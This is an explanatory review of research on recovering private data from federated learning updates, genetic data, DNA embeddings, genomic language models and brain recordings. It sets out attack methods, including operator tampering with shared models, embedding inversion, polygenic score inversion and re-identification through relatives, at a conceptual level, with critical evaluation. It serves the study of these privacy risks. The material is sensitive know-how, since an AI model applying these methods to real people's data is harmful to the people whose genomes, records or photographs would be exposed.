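Guo and colleagues ran a control test on another attack of this kind, which adjusts only the generator's input, z. They replaced the real gradient with random noise but gave the attack the correct label, and it still produced pictures of the right kind of thing. Most of the result came from the label and the generator, so a realistic picture from this attack is poor evidence that the update exposed a particular photograph.

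The generator in that test was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. When Guo and colleagues used it to attack a model trained on a different set of small pictures, the reconstructed images didn't even show the right kind of thing. They conclude that generator-based attacks pose a minimal threat. That is fair for recovering individual photographs, but the attack also needs a label. If the operator inferred it from the update, the participant has leaked the label even though the rest of the picture is invented.

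Attacks that adjust the generator itself can match the original more closely. But the one Guo and colleagues tested worked only on models that use the sigmoid function between layers, which few current models do.

### Diffusion models as priors

*Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies a form of diffusion posterior sampling to a leaked gradient. At each step, the diffusion model predicts a clean image. The attacker computes the gradient this image would produce, then adjusts the image to bring its gradient closer to the leaked one.

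The diffusion model does not have to be trained on pictures like the victim's. It is also good at removing noise, and the paper reports better reconstructions than earlier attacks produced when the victim has added noise to the gradient. But the attack works on the gradient of a single picture, which is the easiest case.

In *GUIDE*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) tried much larger batches. They started with an existing method, the Cocktail Party Attack, which separates the contributions of individual pictures to an update. Its output is rough, so they trained two models to clean it, one of them a diffusion model, and blended the results. They trained both on about 106,000 pairs of rough and original pictures, collected by running the attack on other photographs.

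The cleaning step raised the average PSNR from 12.35 to 14.78 decibels on updates from 256 ImageNet photographs. This means the typical pixel error fell from about 24% of the full brightness range to 18%, which is still large. The results were mixed on two measures of perceptual similarity, where lower scores are better. DreamSim improved from 0.60 to 0.44, but the older LPIPS worsened from 0.48 to 0.54. Carletti and colleagues trust DreamSim because it fits what they see in the pictures.

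The cleaning models receive only the rough reconstruction, so they can't extract anything more from the update. They can correct the first attack's usual mistakes, as Revelio learned to reverse one kind of blur, but they have to fill in missing details using what they learned from other photographs. Carletti and colleagues acknowledge that a reconstruction isn't guaranteed to match the participant's data. Still, their scores barely changed between batches of four and 256, so a large batch alone may not protect a participant against every attack.

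### Adding to the measurement

Two papers from the past year suggest that attackers gain more from a better measurement, or a better understanding of how it was produced, than from a better prior.

Badiya and colleagues attacked vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches. The participants used LoRA, which adapts a large pretrained model by training a small set of added numbers. This makes the updates smaller, so they contain less information about the training pictures. They contain little information about where each patch belongs, so the reconstructed pictures were jumbled.

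In their attack, the operator supplies a model that has extra trainable numbers representing the position of each patch. The gradients for these numbers go back to the operator with the rest of the update. The table gives the PSNR in decibels with and without them. The attacks in both columns use the same kind of generator, trained on pictures similar to the victim's.

| Pictures behind the update | Generator only | Generator and position gradients |
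|---|---|---|
| One small everyday picture | 15.77 | 25.91 |
| Four small everyday pictures | 12.10 | 20.97 |
| One celebrity face | 11.71 | 19.54 |
| One car | 9.04 | 20.78 |
| Sixteen small pictures, eight training steps | 10.79 | 13.58 |

The prior was the same across the columns, so the improvement must have come from the additional gradients, though the prior helped the attacker use them. For two attacks without a generator, the same gradients changed the score for a single small picture by only −0.72 and +1.59 decibels. The benefit also shrank when participants trained for several steps. After eight steps, the full attack scored slightly below one that used no generator.

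Badiya and colleagues describe the operator as honest but curious, meaning it follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives. They argue that participants would accept the altered model because it performs better. But designing a model to leak more is closer to tampering than to passive observation, even if every participant can see the design.

*NL-SME* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) improved the forward model, which describes how training data produce an update. After many local steps, an update is a sum of gradients from a model that kept changing. An earlier method, SME, treats this sum as if it came from a single model on the straight line between the first and last ones. The new attack averages the gradients at two nearby models, which need not lie on that line.

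In a test on updates from 50 small pictures after 250 local steps, an attack that used a better approximation and no generative model scored 23.94 decibels, compared with 18.18 for SME. An attack that added a diffusion prior to a single-model approximation scored 18.45. The diffusion prior therefore made little difference, while the better approximation added more than five decibels.

This result weakens the idea that several steps of local training provide enough protection. However, the main tests used small models with random starting weights, and Xia and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the labels and the training settings. A well-trained model could be much harder to attack.

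### The evidence that modern image models resist

Valadi and colleagues gave an honest-but-curious operator almost every advantage and still found recovery improbable. In their main test, the update came from one training step on one ImageNet photograph, and the attacker knew the label. They tested five modern image models in their standard form. The attack produced a partial picture with recognisable structure for only one model, Swin-T. It produced faint traces of colour for two others and almost pure noise for the remaining two. When the update came from two photographs, the attack on Swin-T also failed.

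They also tested three models that locate objects in photographs, apparently for the first time. None leaked a recognisable picture under normal training. One of them, YOLOv8-nano, revealed faint structure when the participant computed the update in inference mode, which is meant for running a finished model and is not normally used for training.

A reconstruction attack can fail because the update lacks the necessary information or because the search doesn't find it. To distinguish the two, Valadi and colleagues followed a straight path from random noise to the true image. At regular points, they tested whether a step towards the image improved the match with the update more than any of ten random steps of the same size. For the three object detectors under normal training, at least one random step did better 88% to 97% of the time, so a search starting from noise had almost nothing to guide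 it towards the image.

Small design choices strongly affected whether the attack worked. Two versions of the same 18-layer network differed only in whether a rescaling step came before or after the main calculation in each block. The attack recovered recognisable pictures from one version and nothing meaningful from the other. Judging a system by a test on a similar-looking model is therefore risky.

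### What the study says about priors

Valadi and colleagues excluded learned priors because an operator may have no data resembling the participant's. They tried to bound the possible benefit of such priors by using an idealised one that no real attacker would have, the true picture mixed with a known amount of noise. They started the search from mixtures ranging from the intact picture to pure noise, using the five models adapted for 32×32-pixel pictures.

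With Swin-T and its successor SwinV2-T, the attacker got accurate reconstructions from every starting point, even pure noise. For the other three models, the reconstruction was only about as good as the starting image. Valadi and colleagues infer that a prior can help only to the extent that the gradient contains the information.

That is a sensible reading, but the test does not quite set an upper limit on how much generative priors can help. A good starting point helps only at the beginning of the search, while a generator restricts every step. If thousands of unnatural images match an update but only one natural photograph does, a search that starts near the photograph could still drift away from it, whereas a generator might rule out the unnatural images. Valadi and colleagues say their result supports but does not establish the broader claim. They also say their conclusions don't extend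 to attacks with learned priors, and cite one such attack, GradViT (2022), which recovered 224-by-224-pixel images from vision transformers.

They also tested each setting on only one picture, and they chose the ImageNet picture because it was vulnerable on Swin-T. That choice makes the failures on other models more convincing in one way, since the picture was not especially hard to reconstruct, but another picture might have been more vulnerable on those models.

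### Two reviews

Two reviews, one by Guo and colleagues and the other titled *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reach similar conclusions from their own experiments. Du and colleagues call gradient inversion "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible" and found that it works only early in training. Guo and colleagues attribute this to well-trained models producing similar gradients for different pictures, so that matching the gradient no longer identifies the right one.

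The type of model can affect how hard pictures are to recover more than the number of pictures does. In tests by Guo and colleagues, recovering a single picture from a 50-layer network's update was harder than recovering 64 pictures from the update of an 18-layer network in the same family.

Du and colleagues rank the information that attacks assume by how easily a real operator could obtain it. The model, the update and the number of records are readily available. Most generative attacks also require knowledge of what the participant's data look like. This is a strong assumption, but an operator can sometimes meet it. For example, an operator who knows that the participants hold images of faces can train a generator on public ones. Generators did worse when the participant's data differed from the data used to train the generator, and the attacks tended to miss the details that carried the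 most private information.

The newer attack by Xia and colleagues is consistent with the reviews, because its main tests used untrained models, on which the reviews expect attacks to work. But it weakens the case that long local training protects data in the first rounds, when the model has learned little.

### Operators who alter the model

An operator who tampers with the model can recover training data without a generative prior. One method, *Robbing the Fed*, adds a layer that sorts pictures into bins by a property such as brightness. If a bin contains only one picture, the division described earlier recovers it exactly. Guo and colleagues used 1,000 bins and recovered 61 of 64 ImageNet photographs from a single batch.

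The extra layer makes the model larger and is easy to spot. Attacks that change only the model's parameters are harder to notice. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check that participants can run on these parameters before training starts. It argues that, with such checks, tampering attacks "do not constitute a serious threat" to practical systems. But the check helps only if participants run it, and an operator who knew about it might design the changes to pass.

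### An attack that proves its own results

The attack by Diana and colleagues that certifies its own results also relies on tampering. They tested it mainly on tabular data. It uses only the range each value can take, with no generative model or sample of similar data.

The operator gives many neurons in the first layer the same weights but different biases. Each neuron then responds to all the records on one side of a cut through the data, and the cuts are parallel. Subtracting the gradients of two neighbouring neurons leaves only the contribution of the records between their cuts. The difference is zero unless there are records there, in which case the operator makes finer cuts in that region in the next round.

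Between rounds, the operator also changes the last layer of the network, which alters how strongly each record counts. If a slice contains one record, the slice's gradient changes in length but keeps the same direction. If it contains several, their proportions in the gradient change, so the direction almost certainly changes too. The operator can therefore tell when a slice contains only one record, and can then recover that record's exact values by division.

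In the main experiment, one participant held 2,048 records from a US income dataset. The attack recovered all of them within 11 rounds and verified them by round 12, with no false records. An earlier attack by the same researchers took 20 rounds, even though it used a helpful fact about the data that a real attacker wouldn't know. After four rounds, it had produced nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell which were correct.

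Between rounds two and eight, the new attack recovered fewer correct records than the old one, so an attacker who got only a few rounds would have to choose between more records and reliable ones. The new attack also needs a network whose first layer connects every input to every neuron, which is common for tables but not for photographs. In the main experiment, the participant used the same full set of records in every round and sent back a single gradient each time.

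Above all, the participant has to accept the altered model without checking it. Diana and colleagues say that the later layers can have realistic-looking weights, but the first layer they describe contains 1,000 neurons with identical weights, which a participant who looked at it should find very suspicious.

Tampering with the model gives the operator exact records and proof that they are correct, but it leaves evidence in the model that participants could find. An operator who follows the protocol can use a generator to produce a plausible picture, without proof that it is right.

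### The Swedish hospital pilot

Such findings already affect whether hospitals use federated learning. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would need to return to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection reviewed the project and concluded in a 2023 report that the providers' locally trained models might contain sensitive information, and that gradient inversion, though difficult, could let one participant reconstruct another's data. The project ended without an extension.

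Valadi and colleagues present this as a promising project lost because of an uncertain risk. Several of them work for Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company, so they have a stake in the answer. They acknowledge that their experiments can't show the authority was wrong, because the pilot used tables of patient data and they tested image models. Diana and colleagues show that exact recovery from tables is possible, but only for an operator who tampers with the model.

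Averaging also hides less when the group is small. If two participants simply average their models, each can subtract its own contribution and work out the other's. Averaging among hundreds of participants would hide far more from any one of them.

The authority's caution was defensible given what researchers knew in 2023, but patients lost out if the model would have helped them. Valadi and colleagues report that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning. A 2026 government inquiry treats it and similar techniques as ways to share data responsibly, provided that someone assesses the specific risks first. For medical images, that assessment can't rely only on the reassuring results for modern models. Valadi and colleagues warn that hospitals often use small networks and low-resolution pictures, which resemble the set-ups the team found vulnerable.

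## Can genetic data be recovered from partial or processed sequences?

Genetic data can often be recovered, at least in part. Geneticists can infer many of a genome's missing variants from those that remain. Researchers have also recovered thousands of variants per person from lists of disease-risk scores and rebuilt short stretches of DNA from embeddings. An attack that reveals a sequence, a name or a health risk doesn't necessarily reveal the others. Most of these attacks use statistics or a purpose-built decoder instead of a general generative model.

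### Why one variant gives away another

DNA is a string made up of four chemical letters, called bases or nucleotides. Any two people have the same letter at nearly every position, and a position where people differ is called a variant. People inherit one copy of most of their DNA from each parent, so they can have zero, one or two copies of a given form of a variant, and this number is called their genotype.

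Parents pass on DNA in long blocks, so children usually inherit neighbouring variants together, and the same combinations recur across a population. Geneticists call this pattern linkage disequilibrium and use it to infer variants that a test didn't measure. This process, known as imputation, combines the measured variants with a prior drawn from a reference panel of more fully sequenced genomes.

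Suppose a panel contains 1,000 copies of a chromosome, and 200 of them have a T at a certain position. Of those 200, 190 have a risk variant nearby, compared with 10 of the other 800. If we don't know what is at that position, the chance that a copy has the risk variant is 20%. If the copy has the T, the chance rises to 95%, and if not, it falls to about 1%. So leaving the risk variant out of a published genome hides very little if the neighbouring position is still included.

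### The gene that James Watson withheld

James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, published his genome but withheld the gene APOE. One form of this gene, ε4, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The geneticist Dale Nyholt and colleagues then pointed out that others could infer whether Watson carried ε4 from markers about 15,000 letters away. *Routes for breaching and protecting genetic privacy* (Erlich and Narayanan, 2013) describes how a stretch of two million letters around the gene was later removed from the published version.

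Imputation programs now infer APOE types quite accurately. In *Mediterranean-DASH Intervention for Neurodegenerative Delay (MIND) Trial*, a genetic study of people in a diet trial, the imputed type agreed with sequencing in 98.2% of cases. Among people of European ancestry, always guessing that someone lacks the ε4 form would be right about 75% of the time, so the neighbouring variants reveal a lot. Imputation still wrongly assigned ε4 to five participants and missed it in two who carried it. *Association of Uncommon, Noncoding Variants in the APOE Region*, an earlier study, found mismatches of 1.3% for another form, ε2, and 2.3% for ε4.

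Most standard imputation programs treat a person's chromosome as a mosaic of pieces copied from a reference panel, with occasional mutations. They find the pieces that best fit the measured variants and copy the missing letters from them. This works less well for people whose ancestry the panel covers poorly.

*GenoBERT* (2026) proposes a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that learns the relationships between variants and doesn't need a reference panel when it runs. This could help infer variants in people whose ancestries are poorly covered by reference panels, though it would also remove some of their accidental privacy protection. Standard methods leave little room for improvement on common variants such as those in APOE. A mutation found in only one family would remain hard to infer, because it would be missing from both reference panels and models'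 training data if these came from other people's genomes.

### A lasting leak that extends to relatives

A genome, like a face, can't be replaced once it leaks. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (Nemecek, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that a few hundred variants can identify most people, and that a leak also exposes parents, siblings and children who never agreed to share anything.

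A person's relatives can also make them identifiable. *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets* describes a 2018 study in which researchers used an anonymous research participant's DNA to find her surname through relatives who had uploaded their own genetic data to GEDmatch, a genealogy website. The paper also cites an estimate that a database covering 2% of a population contains a third cousin or closer relative of nearly everyone in it.

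In Iceland, the company deCODE Genetics inferred genetic variants of about 200,000 living people who had never given it their DNA. If two cousins are related only through one grandfather and share a stretch of DNA, he almost certainly had it too. By comparing many such pairs, the company could piece together parts of the genome of someone who had never given a sample. Erlich and Narayanan report that Iceland's data protection authority banned the use of this technique without the consent of the people concerned in May 2013.

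### Rebuilding sequences from DNA embeddings

DNA models produce embeddings that researchers can use to predict, for example, what a stretch of DNA does. A hospital might share these embeddings instead of the DNA sequence, hoping to protect patients. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer, 2026) tested whether this protects the sequence, using three models: Nucleotide Transformer v2, Evo 2 and DNABERT-2.

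Each model computes a list of numbers for every token in a stretch of DNA, and the researchers averaged these lists into one. Averaging removes the explicit order of the tokens, but each token's numbers also depend on its neighbours, so the average can still contain information about the order. For each model, the researchers trained a decoder on millions of stretches from the public human reference genome, paired with their embeddings. Each decoder learned to reverse one particular model, as in some attacks on text embeddings.

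They measured success as

similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ length of the longer sequence)

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one letter. Random letters score between 0.34 and 0.44, so a score of 0.5 is much worse than it looks.

| Letters in the sequence | Nucleotide Transformer v2 | Evo 2 | DNABERT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
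| 100 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The decoders recovered 96% of 25-letter sequences exactly from Evo 2 and 71% from Nucleotide Transformer v2. For 100-letter sequences, they recovered only 2% and 4%. These figures may understate the risk, because both decoders were still improving when training stopped.

DNABERT-2 resisted reconstruction much better, but its resistance depends partly on which layer the embedding comes from. In a smaller test with 25-letter sequences, embeddings from the third layer gave a similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.50 for the final layer, which the main test used. A hospital that used an earlier layer would lose much of the protection.

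High similarity can also be uninformative because people's DNA is so alike. When Kreuer and colleagues took 15,000 stretches of 25 letters from real people's genomes, 14,647 were identical to the public reference. An attacker who knew where each stretch came from could reproduce about 98% of them exactly by copying the reference, without using any embedding.

The 338 stretches of DNA that contained a personal variant and did not appear in the decoder's training data provide a better test. The decoder recovered 96% of them exactly from Evo 2 embeddings, 73% from Nucleotide Transformer v2 and none from DNABERT-2. For the first two models, the personal letters must have come mostly from the embeddings, because the reference genome has different letters at those positions. This is the study's best evidence of a real leak, although it covers only single-letter changes.

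### From short sequences to a person

The researchers then tried to identify 1,000 participants in the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection of human genomes. They reconstructed 25-letter stretches from both copies of each person's DNA. A program compared the results with all 1,000 genomes and chose the closest. The table shows the smallest number of locations, among those tested, at which the program identified the right person at least 99% of the time.

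| Locations used | Evo 2 | Nucleotide Transformer v2 | DNABERT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for common variants, positions known | 32 | 32 | 256 |
| Chosen for common variants, positions inferred | 64 | 128 | Not reached |
| Random, positions known | 512 | 512 | 4,096 |
| Random, positions inferred | 2,048 | 2,048 | Not reached |

DNABERT-2 shows that a reconstructed sequence can be very inaccurate and still identify someone. An attacker who knew where each sequence belonged in the genome could combine small clues from 256 locations. When the attacker had to infer the positions by matching sequences to the reference genome, accuracy stayed close to chance. The two cases were also scored differently, so knowing the positions does not explain the whole gap.

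This was a closed-world test, but a larger pool of candidates would not necessarily protect the target. Erlich and Narayanan calculate that picking one person out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, while picking one out of the US population takes about 28. They also cite a set of 45 carefully chosen variants that could match people with an error rate of one in a quadrillion. Those figures assume accurate genotypes, so matching reconstructed ones would require more variants. A more serious obstacle is that the attacker needs a collection of named genomes that includes the target's.

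Real embeddings may also be harder to exploit. The locations that worked best each contained a variant whose rarer form makes up at least 5% of copies in the population, and a hospital has no reason to choose locations that way. The attacker in the tests also knew which direction to read each sequence. Kreuer and colleagues cite two research projects that used averaged embeddings of 70 and 100 letters, but they tested identification only at 25 letters. Longer stretches are harder to reconstruct but more likely to contain a variant, so the effect of length on identification is unclear. Kreuer and colleagues do not cite any service that releases patients' embeddings.

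### Memorisation in genomic models

A DNA model might also reveal sequences from its training data. Nemecek and colleagues planted 100 random sequences of 64 letters among 1,000 others and trained four models on them all. They then gave each model the start of a planted sequence and searched for the rest. Evo, the largest model, returned every planted sequence, including those planted only once, in the three tests where the other training data came from real genomes. DNABERT-2 returned between 9% and 17%. A small model built for the study returned about a tenth of the sequences planted once, but nearly all of those planted 20 times.

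Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, attacked Evo 2 without modifying it. They prompted it with 300 or 500 letters from a genome and generated up to 30 continuations of 5,000 letters each. If at least eight continuations were nearly identical, they treated the group as possibly memorized. They found 888 such groups, 85 of which matched a training sequence over at least 500 letters. After they removed repetitive sequences and those with several matches, 22 remained.

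Even some of those 22 may not be memorised, because related organisms share long stretches of DNA and the model may have learned a sequence from a related organism's DNA. Mao and colleagues excluded results that closely resembled anything in the collection they had used for prompts, which left 11, or four under a stricter rule.

Neither study shows that a model has leaked a patient's genome. The first planted random sequences among data from bacteria, yeast and a mixture of species. The second recovered public DNA from viruses that infect bacteria and from plasmids, small loops of DNA found mainly in bacteria. A long match to a human genome could reveal almost nothing about a person, because most of the sequence would be the same in everyone, so a privacy test would have to count the recovered personal variants. The risk seems greatest when a hospital further trains a large model on data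 from a small group of patients. US rules already restrict the sharing of models trained on controlled genomic data.

### Genotypes from a risk score

A polygenic risk score adds up the effects of many variants on a person's chance of developing a disease:

score = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₙgₙ

Each g is a genotype (0, 1 or 2) and each β is a published weight. Some studies release participants' scores, and customers of genetic testing companies post theirs online to ask for advice.

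Suppose a score uses three variants with weights of 0.37, 0.26 and 0.41, and someone posts a score of 0.78. There are 27 possible combinations of genotypes, but only one gives that total: one copy each of the first and third variants. If the company had rounded the weights to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4, the score would be 0.8 and three combinations would fit.

When a polygenic risk score uses dozens of variants, many combinations of them may produce the same score, even if the weights are precise. Nikitin and Gürsoy (2026), in *Private information leakage from polygenic risk scores*, search for the combinations that match a score and choose the most likely one, based on how common each variant is in the population. They calculated 298 scores for each of 2,535 people in the 1000 Genomes Project and tried to recover the 2,654 variants used in those scores. The median accuracy was 94.6%, and it was 92.7%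 in a smaller test in which the attacker didn't know the person's ancestry.

The attack works only for scores with fairly few variants and precise weights. Nikitin and Gürsoy judged that at least 447 of 4,723 published scoring models were vulnerable. An attacker would also rarely have 298 scores for one person, since the consumer report Nikitin and Gürsoy give as an example has just over 40.

Accuracy was higher for people of African and East Asian ancestry because nearly everyone in those groups has the same genotype at many of the positions used, so an attacker could often guess the genotype without the score. Nikitin and Gürsoy consider these groups more vulnerable, but the higher accuracy didn't make individuals easier to identify.

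The researchers tested identification by using the 2,535 genomes as a stand-in for a genealogy database. With the recovered genotypes, they matched every person to their own genome, whereas guessing the most common genotypes matched nobody. They also identified about 90% of parents, children and siblings and 75% of second-degree relatives, such as grandparents, but the data contained only 34 such pairs. In a simulation with about 487,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, individuals remained easy to match, but their relatives typically fell below the usual cut-offs.

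### Averages and gene activity

Even variant frequencies averaged over many people can reveal that someone took part in a study, because each participant's genotype shifts the averages slightly. Nils Homer and colleagues showed that an attacker who already has a person's DNA can add up these small shifts to test whether that person took part. The attacker doesn't recover any new DNA, but does learn the person's diagnosis if everyone in the group has the same disease.

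Gene activity can reveal genotypes more directly, because some variants make a gene more or less active. Erlich and Narayanan describe a method by Schadt and colleagues that infers several hundred variants from activity levels. After training on a separate dataset, it correctly matched all 580 people in one test to their activity profiles. It works best when both datasets come from the same tissue and laboratory technique. Newer datasets record gene activity in individual cells. The Center for Genetics and Society's *‘Anonymous’ genetic databases vulnerable to privacy leaks* describes a *Cell* paper in which such data from one study exposed private information about people in another.

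### Disease risk and diagnosis

A recovered variant usually indicates a risk of illness, not the illness itself. Many people with APOE ε4 never develop Alzheimer's disease, and many people who develop the disease don't carry the variant. Nikitin and Gürsoy note that an attacker could use genotypes recovered from one set of scores to estimate risks for other diseases. Those estimates would combine errors in the genotypes with the uncertainty of the scores.

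An attacker can learn more about a person's health from their medical record, and may not need to reconstruct any DNA to find it. Nikitin and Gürsoy found that a score based on 27 variants was typically unique for 95% of UK Biobank participants. Someone with access to an anonymised database of genomes and medical records could calculate that score for every record and look for a match with a named person's score. Access is usually restricted, but an insider who found the match could read the person's diagnoses.

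## Can images and words be reconstructed from brain activity?

Researchers can partly reconstruct a picture that someone is looking at if the person lies still in a scanner and has already helped train the system. The result usually shows the right kind of scene but gets details wrong. Other researchers have used surgical implants to decode sentences that people with severe speech loss only imagined saying, with word error rates between 14% and 54%. When the same researchers tried to decode free thought, they got mostly gibberish.

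### From a brain scan to a picture

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen, and gives a number for each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. A decoder, trained on scans of people looking at known photographs, converts these numbers into an embedding of the picture the person is seeing. A diffusion model then generates a picture that fits the embedding. The result is sharp even when the embedding is wrong.

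In *MindEye2*, Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues (2024) trained a model on brain scans from seven people and adapted it to an eighth. The scans came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection for which each person spent 30 to 40 hours looking at everyday photographs. In *Brain-IT*, Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues (2025) did better than *MindEye2* on the same test photographs by grouping voxels that respond to similar things in different people's brains.

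The table gives averages for the four people who completed every session. Identification is how often a photograph matches its own reconstruction better than a randomly chosen one, so guessing would score 50%. Pixel correlation is 1 for a perfect copy.

| System | Hours of scans from the person | Identification | Pixel correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindEye2 | 40 | 93.0% | 0.322 |
| MindEye2 | 1 | 79.2% | 0.195 |
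| Brain-IT | 40 | 96.4% | 0.386 |
| Brain-IT | 1 | 93.0% | 0.331 |

With one hour of scans from a new person, Brain-IT does about as well as MindEye2 does with 40. Beliy and colleagues report meaningful pictures from 15 minutes of scans. However, the new people took part in the same study as the others and looked at the same kind of photographs, so someone scanned elsewhere might need more scanning.

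A test that leaves out the diffusion model gives more direct evidence of what the scans contain. Scotti and colleagues had their decoder pick the photograph a person had seen from 300 candidates. It was right 98.3% of the time with the full data and 57.4% with one hour of data, compared with 0.3% for guessing. However, the correct photograph was always among the candidates, and the researchers reduced noise by averaging the scans from repeated viewings of each photograph. A single viewing would give a weaker signal.

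The last step in MindEye2 redraws the picture to make it more realistic. People preferred the redrawn version 72% of the time, but the rougher version scored higher on several measures of accuracy and was slightly better at predicting the person's actual brain activity. The redrawing evidently added no information about what the person saw.

### Pictures from shuffled brain data

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) argued in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* that some striking results came mostly from the image generator and from overlap between the training and test pictures. They re-examined two systems from 2023, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. The photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset fell into only about 40 clusters, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and the test photographs closely resembled the training ones. Both systems did much worse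 on a dataset designed to avoid this overlap, even producing realistic scenes when the person had been looking at a simple geometric shape. An older method that did not use a diffusion model worked on both datasets.

StableDiffusionReconstruction generated five pictures for each scan and presented the one most similar to the true photograph. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this with scans whose values they had shuffled, which should have destroyed any information about the photograph, and still got convincing pictures. Using the true photograph to choose the best picture had put back some of the information that the shuffling removed. Brain-Diffuser did not select pictures this way.

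There is also a mathematical reason why a decoder may fail on unfamiliar pictures. Both systems used linear regression, whose prediction for a new scan has the form

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + mₙyₙ

where y₁ to yₙ are the embeddings of the training pictures. The scan affects only the weights m. A decoder trained only on giraffes and tennis matches can therefore return only combinations of giraffes and tennis matches, whatever the person is looking at. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse.

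They confirmed the problem by removing one cluster at a time from the training data. The decoder then often failed to place even one picture from that cluster correctly, but its score on the usual two-way identification test often stayed above chance. The reconstruction of a ski slope picture can pass that test by being slightly more like skiing than like a giraffe, even if it shows no skier.

### Later tests with unfamiliar objects

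MindEye2 avoids two of these problems. It keeps the first image it generates instead of choosing the best of several, and unlike the two older systems, it can reproduce a photograph almost exactly from the photograph's true embedding. But its test photographs came from the same overlapping dataset, and Scotti and colleagues acknowledge that it has worked only on natural scenes of that kind.

In *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested the overlap directly. They removed every photograph in a broad category, such as animals, from one person's training data, then tested the decoder on photographs from that category. They did this for 12 categories and four people. Software checked whether each reconstruction contained the right object, so the reconstruction of a zebra photograph counted only if it also showed a zebra.

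They also tried to remedy this by using a separate model to predict how the person's brain would respond to photographs from the missing category, then training the decoder on these artificial scans as well. The table shows the percentage of reconstructions with the right object.

| Decoder | Category in training | Category missing | Missing, with artificial scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 33.0 | 7.3 | 27.3 |
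| MindEye2 | 44.3 | 9.6 | 28.8 |
| Brain-IT | 49.5 | 31.2 | 38.6 |

The criticism holds up well for the first two decoders, which lost almost four-fifths of their success. MindEye2 failed even though it had trained on other people's responses to the missing category. Its two-way identification score fell only from 93.0% to 83.5%, so a high score on that test is weak evidence that a reconstruction shows the right object. Brain-IT kept nearly two-thirds of its success, so it must be doing more than sorting scans into familiar categories. But even with the category in its training data, it reconstructed the right object only about half the time.

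The artificial scans somewhat increase the privacy risk of decoding. Whoever runs a decoder could use them to prepare it for things the person never looked at during training, without scanning the person again.

### Imagined pictures

People in a scanner can also imagine a picture instead of looking at one. Imagined pictures are harder to decode because the brain signal is weaker, and harder to check because nobody else can see them. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) compared published results for five decoders. Accuracy, measured by how often human judges matched a reconstruction to the right picture, was 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined pictures than for seen ones. The original studies differed, so the review doesn't treat this as a controlled comparison.

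In every study in the review that scored a reconstructed image, participants recalled a picture the researchers had shown them earlier. None of them tested whether a decoder could reconstruct an image a participant had made up. The review also warns that a generator can produce most of a convincing result by itself. It notes that *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, a 2025 reanalysis, raised this concern about a published study of mental images.

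### Words from scanners and sensors

A language decoder can use a language model as its prior, much as a speech recogniser does. Jerry Tang and colleagues built an influential example in 2023. According to Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*, the system proposes many word sequences, predicts the brain response to each, and compares the predictions with the actual scan. The forward model is the part that predicts the brain responses. A sentence that fits may share the original's meaning but not its wording, because the blood oxygen levels measured by the scan change over seconds, while people say several words a second.

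Since the language model writes the sentences, it can be hard to tell how much of their content came from the brain. Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, tried to reduce this doubt. Six people watched captioned videos in a scanner, and a linear decoder learned to predict the meaning of the captions, expressed as numbers, from their brain activity. For a new scan, a program changed a candidate description word by word until its meaning matched the decoded one. The method also produced descriptions of videos that participants were only remembering. It worked without signals from the brain's main language areas, which suggests that it picked up what happened in the video rather than words the participants were saying to themselves.

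Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) record brain activity without an MRI scanner. EEG measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) decoded individual words from recordings of 723 people who were reading or listening. Their system could decode some words absent from its training data. MEG worked better than EEG, and reading was easier to decode than listening.

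EEG's worse performance matters for privacy because people can wear an EEG cap, while *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* describes MEG as expensive and cumbersome. *Brain-CLIPLM* argues that EEG is currently better suited to recovering a sentence's key words than the whole sentence. A language model would then have to supply the rest.

### Inner speech and brain implants

Implanted electrodes record brain activity far more precisely. An earlier implant study, *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, distinguished eight silently spoken words with 79% accuracy in one participant but only 23% in the other. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

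Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, went on to decode whole sentences. Their four participants had little or no intelligible speech because of a stroke or the nerve disease ALS, and each had electrodes in the motor cortex, which helps control movement. Three of them imagined saying sentences they were given, and the system wrote down the words in real time. It had been trained on up to an hour of each person's imagined speech, along with earlier recordings of them trying to speak.

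With a vocabulary of 50 words, word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two participants also used a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates from 26% to 54%. Those participants wanted the device to decode their words, and preferred imagining speech because trying to speak is tiring.

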